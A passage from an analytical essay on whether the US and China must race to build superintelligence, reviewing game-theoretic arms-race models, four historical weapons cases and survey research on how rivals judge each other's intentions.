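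They found a stranger arrangement that works. It sorts governments into three groups by how keen they are to arm. The very tough ones, including all the committed racers, say "dove". So do the normal ones, which have the highest costs and are the most reluctant to arm. Those in between, the fairly tough, say "hawk". What follows depends on both messages:

| | Rival says "dove" | Rival says "hawk" |
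|---|---|---|
| **Own message is "dove"** | Normal governments hold back; very tough ones arm | Both arm |
| **Own message is "hawk"** | Both arm | Neither arms |

Each group has a reason to send the message it does. Normal governments would get into more races if they said "hawk". The very tough want to be the only ones armed, and posing as a dove gives them the best chance of that. The fairly tough care most about matching their rival, and saying "hawk" guarantees that they will know what the rival will do. Once they have identified themselves, there is a gap between the very tough and the normal governments that remain. The contagion can't cross that gap, so two normal governments that exchange dovish messages can both accept the small risk of being wrong about each other.

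Baliga and Sjöström show that talk can reduce the probability of an arms race from one to almost zero, provided that committed racers are rare enough. Applied to the example with evenly spread costs, their equations imply that neither side arms about 44% of the time if 5% of governments are committed racers, 65% if 1% are, and 86% if one in a thousand are. Even 44% is a large improvement on a certain arms race, but peace is nearly certain only if committed racers are very rare.

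Talk has other limits. Both sides can ignore it, and then the race goes ahead as before. Normal governments sometimes trust a very tough one and suffer for it, and this risk exists under any arrangement of talk that gives peace a chance. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk is useless because each side prefers to race whatever the other does. Baliga and Sjöström's example of an insincere dove is Hitler, who made a naval agreement with Britain in 1935. Their example of a hawk is Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later negotiated successful arms control with it.

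In this model, both the most peaceful and the most dangerous Chinas would give an assurance like Vice Premier Ding's. The assurance would still be useful to hear, because a fairly tough China would have said something harsher. Real diplomats may not choose their messages this way. The model also treats each country as a single decision-maker, but Baliga and Sjöström note that real countries contain extremists who may gain from a quarrel.

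### Signals that cost something

Andrew Kydd modelled the same problem in a 1997 article in *World Politics*, "Game Theory and the Spiral Model". As Baliga and Sjöström describe it, the article divides states into greedy ones that want war and security seekers that want peace, and neither side knows which kind it faces. Because there are no governments in between for fear to spread through, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare. The game also lasts for several periods, so what a state builds early can reveal which kind it is. Kydd's later book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* is also about how states come to trust each other.

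Whether a signal is convincing depends on how much each kind of state gives up by sending it. Suppose Washington will hold back if China makes some sacrifice, and will race if it doesn't. A security-seeking China has the trust-game payoffs from the first table. A dominance-seeking China has the same payoffs, except that it values racing alone at 5. If the sacrifice lowers China's payoff by 1, a security-seeking China makes it and gets 4 − 1 = 3, which is better than the 2 it would get from a mutual race. A dominance-seeking China also makes it, races while Washington holds back, and gets 5 − 1 = 4. Because both kinds of state make the sacrifice, Washington can't use it to tell which kind it faces.

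Requiring a larger sacrifice does not help. The security-seeking China will give up at most 2 to avoid a mutual race, while the dominance-seeking one will give up as much as 3 for the chance to win alone. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the dominance-seeking China would therefore also deter the security-seeking one. To tell them apart, the signal has to require a larger sacrifice from a state that plans to race than from one that does not.

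Handing over the chips needed for the largest AI training projects might meet this test. Suppose doing so lowers a security-seeking China's payoff by 1, because it can manage without them, but lowers a dominance-seeking China's payoff by 4, because it would be giving up most of its chance of winning. The security-seeking China now prefers to signal, which gives it a payoff of 3 rather than 2, while the dominance-seeking China prefers not to, because signaling would give it 1 rather than 2.

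A signal can also be useful if a few dominance-seekers are willing to fake it. Suppose Washington initially thinks there is a 40% chance that China seeks dominance, and is confident that a security-seeking China would hold back. If a security-seeking China would always make the sacrifice but a dominance-seeking China would do so only one time in five, seeing the sacrifice should lower Washington's estimate from 40% to about 12%. In the trust game, that is enough to change the best American choice from racing to restraint. But Washington would have to estimate how often a dominance-seeker would make the sacrifice, which requires some knowledge of what dominance-seekers in Beijing would find painful.

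### Models built for AI

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses how much safety work to do. This work slows teams down, so one that cuts corners may win but cause a disaster. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, credit the paper with first formalising the "race to the bottom" in this field. Teams in the model become more reckless if they know too much about each other's progress, because a team that learns it is slightly behind can see that dropping a little safety work would put it in front.

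So learning more about China could help or harm, depending on what one learns. In the 2016 model, information about capabilities increases the danger. In Baliga and Sjöström's, shared knowledge of what one side wants can stop a race. An intelligence agency that counts Chinese chips accurately but misjudges Chinese aims could give Washington only the harmful kind of information.

Later authors tried to fill gaps in the 2016 model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, object that it leaves out the incentives behind the players' investment decisions. Roussel and colleagues also change how it values disaster. Their version, unlike the original, allows losing control of AI to be far worse than losing to a rival.

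#### The trust dilemma

Advocates of racing usually model the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, which a 2026 forum post rejects in its title, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman also reject this model in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept two premises of the case for racing: that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. But they argue that these premises make the situation a trust game.

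The illustrative payoffs are 10 if both sides hold back, 2 for racing while the rival holds back, 1 if both race, and 0 for holding back while the rival races. Racing alone scores only 2 because it risks war and loss of control, and because even if a superintelligence stayed under control, the few people in charge of it might use it to end democracy at home.

On these payoffs, if q is the chance that China races, holding back averages 10 − 10q and racing averages 2 − q, so restraint is better unless q is above eight in nine. Washington would need little expertise on China to judge whether the chance was that high. But the threshold is this high only because mutual restraint is worth 10. Katzke and Futerman write that their analysis holds even if states prefer restraint only mildly. Mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium in that case, but if it were worth 2.1 instead of 10, Washington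 would do better to race whenever the chance of a Chinese race was above one in eleven. Those who believe that the United States could win safely would value racing alone above mutual restraint, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which American leaders decide to build superintelligence because of what they believe about China. The leaders think that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States does not. They regard Chinese supremacy as just as bad as losing control, so they build. If they had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, they would have waited. The example assumes that an American project would remove the Chinese danger completely, which favors racing, since China might attack the project or steal its results.

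#### RAND's two games

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND model two countries that each choose between developing AGI at a normal pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either speeds up, both lose the same amount, c, to reflect the added danger, which could come from misuse, loss of control or war.

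Speeding up alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than the shared cost c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a coordination game, in which mutual restraint and a mutual race are both stable. Suppose coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 40, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. The gain is then 0.3 × 60, or 18, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a coordination game when the shared cost passes 18. Abraham and colleagues do not say which of the two games the United States and China are in.

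Their payoffs imply that, in the coordination game, a country should hold back if the probability that its rival speeds up is less than 1 − gain/cost. With a gain of 18 and a cost of 24, that threshold is 25%. With the same gain and a cost of 90, it is 80%. If the danger is only just large enough to turn the dilemma into a coordination game, even a small chance that the rival speeds up is therefore enough to make restraint not worthwhile.

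Two of the assumptions matter a great deal. The first is that one hasty country creates the full shared danger, so a second adds none. Speeding up is therefore always the best reply to a rival that has done so, as it was in the worked example once the danger from a lone racer was added. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two hasty countries were more dangerous than one. The second assumption is that both countries have the same information and see the risks and rewards in the same way. This excludes the possibility that China wants something unexpected or that Washington misreads it, so the model can't show whether uncertainty about intentions causes races.

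In a second version, each country chooses a pace and keeps to it over a series of rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from ordinary AI. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and careful development earns more in the meantime. Suppose a country that speeds up alone makes a net gain of 6 when AGI arrives. If the game were played once, it would be a prisoner's dilemma. But if careful development earns 1 more than speeding up alone in each round before AGI arrives, mutual restraint is stable as long as the chance of AGI arriving in each round is below one in seven. On this reasoning, cooperation should become harder as AGI seems closer, even if neither country's aims change. A later RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), adds dangers that accumulate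 along the way, such as misuse and proliferation, and suggests that they could create conditions for cooperation.

#### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues published their model in May 2026 as a preprint, without peer review. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe. In the model, a leading country and a lagging one each decide whether to race or pause, and four variables determine what is in their interest:

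- the capability gap, which is how far ahead the leader is
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1
- technological uncertainty, which determines how far a lead in capability makes victory more likely

They assume that racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe and that pausing carries none. Four outcomes are then possible.

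| World | What the countries do |
|---|---|
| Safe harmony | Both pause, because catastrophe would cost too much |
| Trust | Each would pause if it expected the other to pause, and race if it expected a race |
| Preemption | Both race, because each fears a rival's victory more than catastrophe |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it |

The paper's formulas give how bad catastrophe must be to move the countries from one world to another. If the two countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is as low as in the paper's first example, both race when catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the trust world, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. These three ranges correspond to the three versions of the worked example, and what each side expects of the other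 matters only in the middle range.

These boundaries are sensitive to the 15% assumption. The same formulas with other risks give the following values:

| Assumed chance of catastrophe from racing | Both race if its cost is below | Trust world | Both pause if its cost is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 2.9 to 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.6 to 21 | 21 |

Greater risk raises, rather than lowers, the level at which a country would pause alone, because in the model a country that takes more risk also goes faster. A rival accepting a 30% chance of disaster is much harder to beat than one accepting 5%, so pausing against it means almost certain defeat. As racing becomes more reckless, the trust world therefore grows, and each country's beliefs about the other matter over a wider range.

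Uncertainty about the technology has an even larger effect. With the risk back at 15%, doubling this uncertainty lowers the boundaries from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Competitors have less reason to cut corners if doing so might not bring victory. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 moves the boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9, which fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's view that doubts about a decisive advantage weaken the case for racing.

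The subversion world may be the most relevant if the United States is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both countries behaved alike, and catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best to pause even if the laggard races, and the laggard does best to race even if the leader pauses. This resembles Amodei's worry that democracies can slow down only as much as their lead allows, but here the leader should slow down anyway, because it still has a 62% chance of winning and avoids the danger of its own racing.

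The formulas describe slow, careful development better than a lasting ban, because a country that pauses can still win. Even between equals, a pausing country beats a racing one 18% of the time, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. Under a ban, neither country would get the benefits of superintelligence, so the payoff from mutual restraint would have to change.

### What the numbers rest on

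Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster as bad as human extinction or permanent loss of control. Median estimates for extinction alone are often around 5%. Respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31%. But these figures are opinions about advanced AI in general. They do not measure how much danger a race would add, and they do not support the assumption that a careful project would be perfectly safe.

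The other inputs have even less behind them.

| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Capability gap | Analysts can count chips, spending and research results, but have no tested way to turn them into a chance of winning |
| Chance of catastrophe from racing | Surveys of expert opinion |
| Value of coming first | Assumed |
| Cost of catastrophe | Assumed |
| Technological uncertainty | Assumed |
| Spread of possible governments in Baliga and Sjöström's model | Assumed |
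| Probability that China races | Judgement, based on whatever evidence about China one accepts |

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising. They cite open letters by scientists, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed that year. Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Britain, and none of it quantifies the cost. Their model also assumes that both countries agree on the cost, and they leave the case in which Washington and Beijing disagree to future work. If American leaders came to fear losing control of AI and Chinese leaders did not, the two countries would be in different columns of the first table, and each could misread the other by assuming that they both saw the same game.

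The spread of possible governments may be the hardest input to estimate, because analysts can observe only one Chinese government at a time. But they can study how past governments in similar positions behaved, and some of those governments' archives are now open.

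## Past arms races in which the rival's aims later became known

Four past cases are well enough documented to compare what a government believed about a rival with what was true, and to see whether it changed course once it found out. In two of them, the United States hurried to match a weapons programme that turned out to be much smaller than it had feared. In the third, it gave up biological weapons while the Soviet Union secretly built more of them. In the fourth, Western governments learned after 1983 that Soviet leaders might have been expecting an attack that Washington had no plan to make.

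### The German atomic bomb

Fear of a Nazi bomb led Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other émigré physicists to press for atomic research in the United States. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein dates the peak of that fear to mid-1942. That summer Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they "should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". Compton had seen no intelligence about Germany and assumed that German scientists were as clever as his own. Wellerstein thinks the fear was genuine, but notes that it also helped Compton argue for speeding up his project.

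Compton correctly judged what German physicists knew but misjudged what their government would do with it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) reports that Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942. His armaments chief, Albert Speer, and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the workers and raw materials for other weapons. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says only that Germany had decided by the end of 1942. German scientists continued modest reactor research and thought it extremely unlikely that anyone else would succeed. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb at about the time the United States moved from research to production.

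Hitler sought dominance as clearly as any ruler in history, but he did not race to build an atomic bomb. An analyst who knew only his ambitions would have expected him to race. To predict correctly, the analyst would also have needed to know what physicists were telling Albert Speer, the armaments minister, about how long a bomb would take. Similarly, a Chinese government with very aggressive aims might stay out of a race to superintelligence because it thought the technology was decades away.

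The Allies were slow to realise that they had overestimated the German bomb programme. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the programme was making no real progress. It had a spy in German scientific publishing, could easily trace the physicist Werner Heisenberg's movements, and saw no sign of the factories a bomb would need. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German bomb was unlikely but could not accept this as final while reports of German raw materials remained unexplained. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

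The Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed the Allied armies, settled most of the remaining doubt. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg, and its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until Allied troops had seized the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

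The discovery that Germany was not building a bomb did not stop or slow the project. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, said he no longer had a reason to be there, and he was the only scientist to leave. The bomb had been conceived as a deterrent against a nuclear-armed Hitler, but by then the target was Japan, which had no bomb. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in June 1943 that the emphasis of the work would shift if they had Japan in mind rather than Germany.

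According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the scientists were right to push for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew, but better intelligence could have delayed nuclear weapons and freed resources worth 0.4% of American economic output in 1944. Without the American project, the Soviet Union would have had no secrets to steal and would have taken longer to build its own bomb. The case for racing in 1942 rested on uncertainty and was already weak by the end of 1943, but Groves could keep making it by demanding proof that no German bomb existed, which nobody could supply until Germany surrendered.

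### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, that October. American intelligence agencies began forecasting a large Soviet lead in missiles, known as the missile gap. Late that year the CIA expected 100 Soviet missiles by 1960 and the Air Force expected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The worry was a surprise attack. According to a 1960 estimate printed in the State Department Office of the Historian's *National Intelligence Estimate*, if the Soviet Union built missiles at the fastest of three assumed rates, by about mid-1961 its first salvo could severely damage most American bomber bases.

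The agencies' forecasts differed widely. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) list the forecasts each agency had made a year earlier. The table compares them with the revised figures in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, a top-secret estimate from September 1961.

| Who made the estimate | Soviet missiles ready to fire in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
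|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Air Force, dissenting in September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |
| All the other agencies, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |

Even the lowest of these estimates may have been too high. The Arms Control Association counts two Soviet missiles deployed by the end of 1960. Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear adviser at the time, recalled that the correct number for 1961 was four, compared with about forty American missiles. The September estimate gave a range because it allowed for launchers that satellites might have missed.

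The mistake was partly about intentions. Analysts had a rough idea of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce, and for years they reported that figure as the threat. In January 1960, Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress that the estimates would now cover what the Soviet Union would probably do, rather than what it could do in theory. According to the September 1961 estimate, the missile force was small because Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better design.

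The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. He bragged that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. In a June 1959 paper, CIA analysts accepted his claim of mass production as fact. This is one kind of deception Rosato warns of.

Satellites exposed Khrushchev's bluff. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former CIA analysts Bird and Bird, reports that one Corona satellite flight in August 1960 returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. But intelligence analysts had to prove a negative, as Groves had demanded in 1944, and a photograph of an empty forest showed only that there were no missiles in that forest. Agencies that believed the Soviet force was large did not change their minds until satellites had covered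 most of the likely sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the West, also reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. According to a memo published by the Office of the Historian, the official figure in early September was still 50–100 launchers, though the memo's author already thought that too high. By the end of the month, the official figure was 10–25.

The United States then built a very large missile force anyway. President Kennedy, who had campaigned on the missile gap, took office in January 1961. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* recommended buying 100 Minuteman missiles for protected sites in the 1963 budget, when the Air Force wanted 600. The military did not get everything it asked for, but the purchases continued year after year. A planning document held by the National Security Archive projected a force of 1,054 land-based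 missiles and 656 on submarines by 1968. For comparison, another estimate published by the Office of the Historian put Soviet land-based launchers at 205–235 in mid-1964.

McNamara (1967), in *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*, defended the size of this force. He said 400 warheads would be enough to destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry, and that forces on alert carried over 2,200. He did not believe the Soviet Union was trying to gain the ability to disarm the United States, but he called the question irrelevant "in a sense", because Washington would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever Moscow intended. Yet he conceded elsewhere in the speech that the United States would not have needed so many weapons with more accurate information about Soviet plans. Soviet intentions therefore greatly affected how large a deterrent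 the United States needed, though not whether it needed one.

Most of the American build-up came after the correction, so it was not purely a response to a mistake. The September 1961 estimate included a correct prediction that Soviet leaders would eventually want several hundred missiles. Albert Wohlstetter (1974) examined 51 forecasts that defence secretaries gave Congress and found that after the missile gap, the United States tended to underestimate future Soviet forces. Soviet weakness lasted only a few years after 1961, and it is hard to say how much of the later growth was a reaction to the American build-up.

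### Soviet biological weapons

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. His advisers thought the weapons were unpredictable and added little to an arsenal that already included nuclear ones. They also worried that poorer countries would learn from continued American work how to kill large numbers of people cheaply. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. The convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons but does not provide for inspections.

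American officials hoped that the Soviet Union would show similar restraint, but it began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme in the early 1970s. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes this expansion using interviews with former participants and the few available documents. The programme used the new methods of genetic engineering and employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines.

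Western governments took almost two decades to learn how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The American government suspected an accident at a weapons plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including Matthew Meselson of Harvard, found that plausible. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the programme. The American and British governments pressed Mikhail Gorbachev about it in private, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the work had continued and ordered it to stop. After investigating in Russia, Meselson and his colleagues showed in 1994 that most of the Sverdlovsk victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory.

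Some Soviet officials seem to have thought that the Americans were cheating too. Ken Alibek, once second-in-command at Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon's announcement and assumed the American programme had continued in secret. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991. The American government may have encouraged this suspicion. The historian and former diplomat Raymond Garthoff reported in 2000 that American double agents had given Moscow false information about a secret biological programme, apparently to mislead Soviet weapons planners.

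It is uncertain how far disbelief explains the Soviet decision. Alibek joined the programme in 1975, after the leadership had approved its expansion, so he is a better witness to what the staff believed than to why the leadership expanded it. Ambitious scientists also promoted the work. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded officials that genetic engineering had military uses, and the programme paid for a field of research that the Soviet Union had neglected. Officials who wanted the weapons for their own sake could cheat with little risk because there would be no inspections. The records that might settle the question are still closed.

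Nixon's decision also gave Moscow little reason to revise its view of American aims, even though it was sincere. The United States was giving up something of little military value, according to his own advisers, and outsiders could not check that the work had stopped. An American government planning to continue in secret could therefore have made the same announcement.

The United States did not resume its offensive programme when it discovered the deception. Its nuclear weapons still protected it from a Soviet attack, so it could tolerate holding back while its rival raced, which is usually the worst result in the games described earlier. If the United States held back from superintelligence for 17 years and then learned of a secret Chinese project, it might not have that protection.

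### The war scare of 1983

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ordered its officers abroad to look for signs that the West was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the effort RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, passed the instructions to his British handlers. The instructions included counting lighted windows at the Ministry of Defence at night and reporting any rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Gordievsky said that his colleagues did not believe in the threat but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them. Those reports could then strengthen Moscow's fears.

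In November 1983 NATO held an exercise called Able Archer, in which its commanders practised releasing nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. Leonard Perroots, the head of intelligence for the American air force in Europe, noticed this and advised against raising the American alert. If Soviet commanders feared an attack, an American alert could have looked to them like the start of one.

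The US government changed its view of Soviet fears more than once. In May 1984 a special American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board reviewed the evidence in 1990 and found that conclusion overconfident. It judged that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" without knowing it. It also found that Perroots and his fellow officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had told them how frightened Soviet leaders might be. The government kept the board's report secret until 2015.

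Some historians believe learning of Soviet fears changed President Reagan's policy. He wrote in his diary on 18 November 1983 that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that Washington ought to tell them nobody intended to attack them. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about common interests, and in his memoirs he recalled being surprised that many Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid of America. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), argues that his policy changed at this point and that the war scare was an important reason.

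The timing casts some doubt on this. Reagan probably wrote the diary entry before he had seen much intelligence on Moscow's reaction to the exercise. That autumn he had also watched *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that depressed him, and received a briefing on American nuclear war plans. His secretary of state, George Shultz, had been arguing for talks since early in the year. Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union who worked on the January speech, says Reagan had wanted to negotiate all along and was waiting until American forces were stronger.

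Simon Miles, in "The War Scare That Wasn't" (2020), used archives from Soviet-bloc countries to argue that Moscow watched Able Archer closely but never thought an attack was imminent. If he is right, the estimate of May 1984 was more accurate than the board's later criticism of it, and Gordievsky's reports may have led Western leaders to overestimate Soviet fear. That error would have done little harm, since it encouraged Reagan to offer reassurance that required him to give up almost nothing, whereas underestimating Soviet fear during the exercise could have been catastrophic.

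### Which view the cases support

None of the four cases supports the strongest claim, that a rival's aims and beliefs make no difference. Germany and the United States were at war and had similar knowledge of atomic physics, so each had good reason to fear that the other would build an atomic bomb, but only the United States built one. Even in a world war, fear of an enemy was not enough to start a race, because Germany thought the weapon would arrive too late.

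The American side of the same case is better evidence for the structural view, because fear of a possible German bomb was enough for the United States to start a crash programme in 1942. The biological weapons case also gives advocates of racing some support, since the Soviet Union raced while the United States held back. But if Alibek's account is typical, Soviet officials raced partly because they misjudged the United States. A China specialist would call that evidence for studying what each side believes about the other.

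Outsiders have found it easier to learn a rival's aims with atomic bombs and missiles than with biological weapons. By the end of 1943 British analysts had judged the German atomic programme correctly from the evidence available to them, and by late 1961 American analysts had done the same for Soviet missiles. They did so mainly by looking for the factories and launch sites that a large programme would need, rather than by interpreting speeches. This method failed for Soviet biological weapons because the laboratories could pass for civilian ones, but human sources eventually revealed the truth.

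Accurate knowledge of a rival was of limited use once a weapons programme was under way. The Manhattan Project continued after the German threat had ended. By November 1944 the United States had built most of the plants that a bomb required, and it had another enemy, Japan, to use the bomb on. The Minuteman programme also outlasted the belief in a missile gap. In 1961 the Air Force, weapons manufacturers and members of Congress all had reasons to want more missiles, and the prospect of future Soviet growth gave them a new justification. Today's calls for an AI Manhattan Project therefore raise the question of what would end such a project if China turned out not to be racing.

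A race that outlasts its original reason is awkward for both China specialists and structural theorists. The specialists hope that better information will lead to better decisions, but information that arrives two years into a programme may change nothing. The theorists explain racing by fear, but this race continued after the original fear had gone. They could answer that states always find something else to fear, and the Soviet Union did become an atomic power in 1949. That answer makes the theory harder to test, because it no longer matters which fear was justified.

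### The limits of nuclear analogies

Four cases cannot show how often governments misjudge their rivals, especially when historians chose them for their drama. Governments that judged a rival's programme correctly and did nothing give historians little to write about. The two best-known cases both involve exaggerated threats, which may make exaggeration seem more common than it is. American intelligence, by contrast, underestimated how soon the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. According to the historian Vince Houghton, officials thought 1953 was the earliest probable date, but the Soviet Union succeeded almost four years before that. The same intelligence services had assessed the German bomb programme correctly during the war, so being right about one rival did not ensure that they were right about another.

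The source of an estimate can affect its accuracy as much as the difficulty of the subject. The Air Force gave the highest figures for Soviet missiles and stood to gain the most from an American build-up. Rendall and colleagues compare the technology companies that lobby for an AI race to past groups that had privileged information and exaggerated foreign threats. Psychologists have found that people also misjudge rivals for reasons that don't depend on anyone's interests.

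Analysts can't count AI the way they counted launchers in 1961, and bluffing may be easier. The AI researcher Missy Cummings has warned, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that a country could quite easily fake advances in AI and lead its rivals to spend heavily on imitating something that does not exist. Khrushchev did this with rockets, even though they were much easier to check.

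Researchers often draw on nuclear history despite these differences. Sophia Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use this history to suggest lessons for AI. The works often note that AI is software with uses throughout the economy, that private companies lead its development, that it is advancing very quickly, and that no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has persuaded governments that the danger is real. Scholars in the review tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. A government project to build superintelligence for military advantage would fit the comparison better than the rivalry between companies selling chatbots.

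Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful without being close. Nuclear history supplies concepts such as deterrence, makes bold proposals for international control easier to discuss, and shows what is likely to fail. Toby Ord, whose work she reviews, notes that Soviet spies obtained key ideas from the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary secrecy, and infers that rivals would stay close behind any secret AI project. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work she also reviews, examine the 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, so an AI agreement that froze an American lead would probably look unfair to China.

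These warnings are reasonable, but they do not establish how a future race would go. Hatz reports the objection that the nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can rerun it to see which decisions mattered. If Germany had begun a serious bomb programme in 1942, historians would probably treat the American decision to race as an obvious success, even though American officials would have known no more than they actually did.

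The analogy is most useful where AI leaves physical traces. Mauricio Baker, whose study of arms control Hatz includes, thinks that by focusing on hardware such as chips, governments could make checking an AI treaty no harder than checks they have managed before. Large data centres need buildings and a lot of electricity, so an analyst might look for them much as British intelligence looked for German factories. But as with Biopreparat's laboratories, finding a site would not reveal what it was for.

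## Studies of how people judge a rival's intentions

Accurate information about a rival does not always change policy. The Manhattan Project continued after its leaders learned that Germany was not building a bomb. Leaders may also refuse to believe such information. Researchers have used surveys, experiments and archives to study how people judge a rival's aims, and their results suggest when American officials might believe good research on China.

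### How the two publics read each other

In 2016 the political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, and they published the results in *World Politics* in 2024. Respondents considered two conflicts between the countries, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, reports that people in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other side offensively. Chinese respondents viewed American intentions much more negatively than Americans viewed Chinese ones.

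The experimenters asked some respondents to consider the other side's perspective before answering, which many scholars recommend as a remedy for mistrust. Doing so made Americans more willing to reciprocate a conciliatory Chinese step, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate after a conciliatory American step, which they took as a sign of weakness. If Chinese leaders reasoned the same way about AI, an American pause might encourage them to speed up.

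The result undermines the China specialists less than it seems to, because respondents had to imagine the other side's view without any new information about it. Someone who already thinks Washington is hostile will imagine a hostile official. Abbe instead recommends "perspective seeking", or gathering information about a rival to test one's own assumptions. China specialists do this when they read party documents and interview Chinese researchers.

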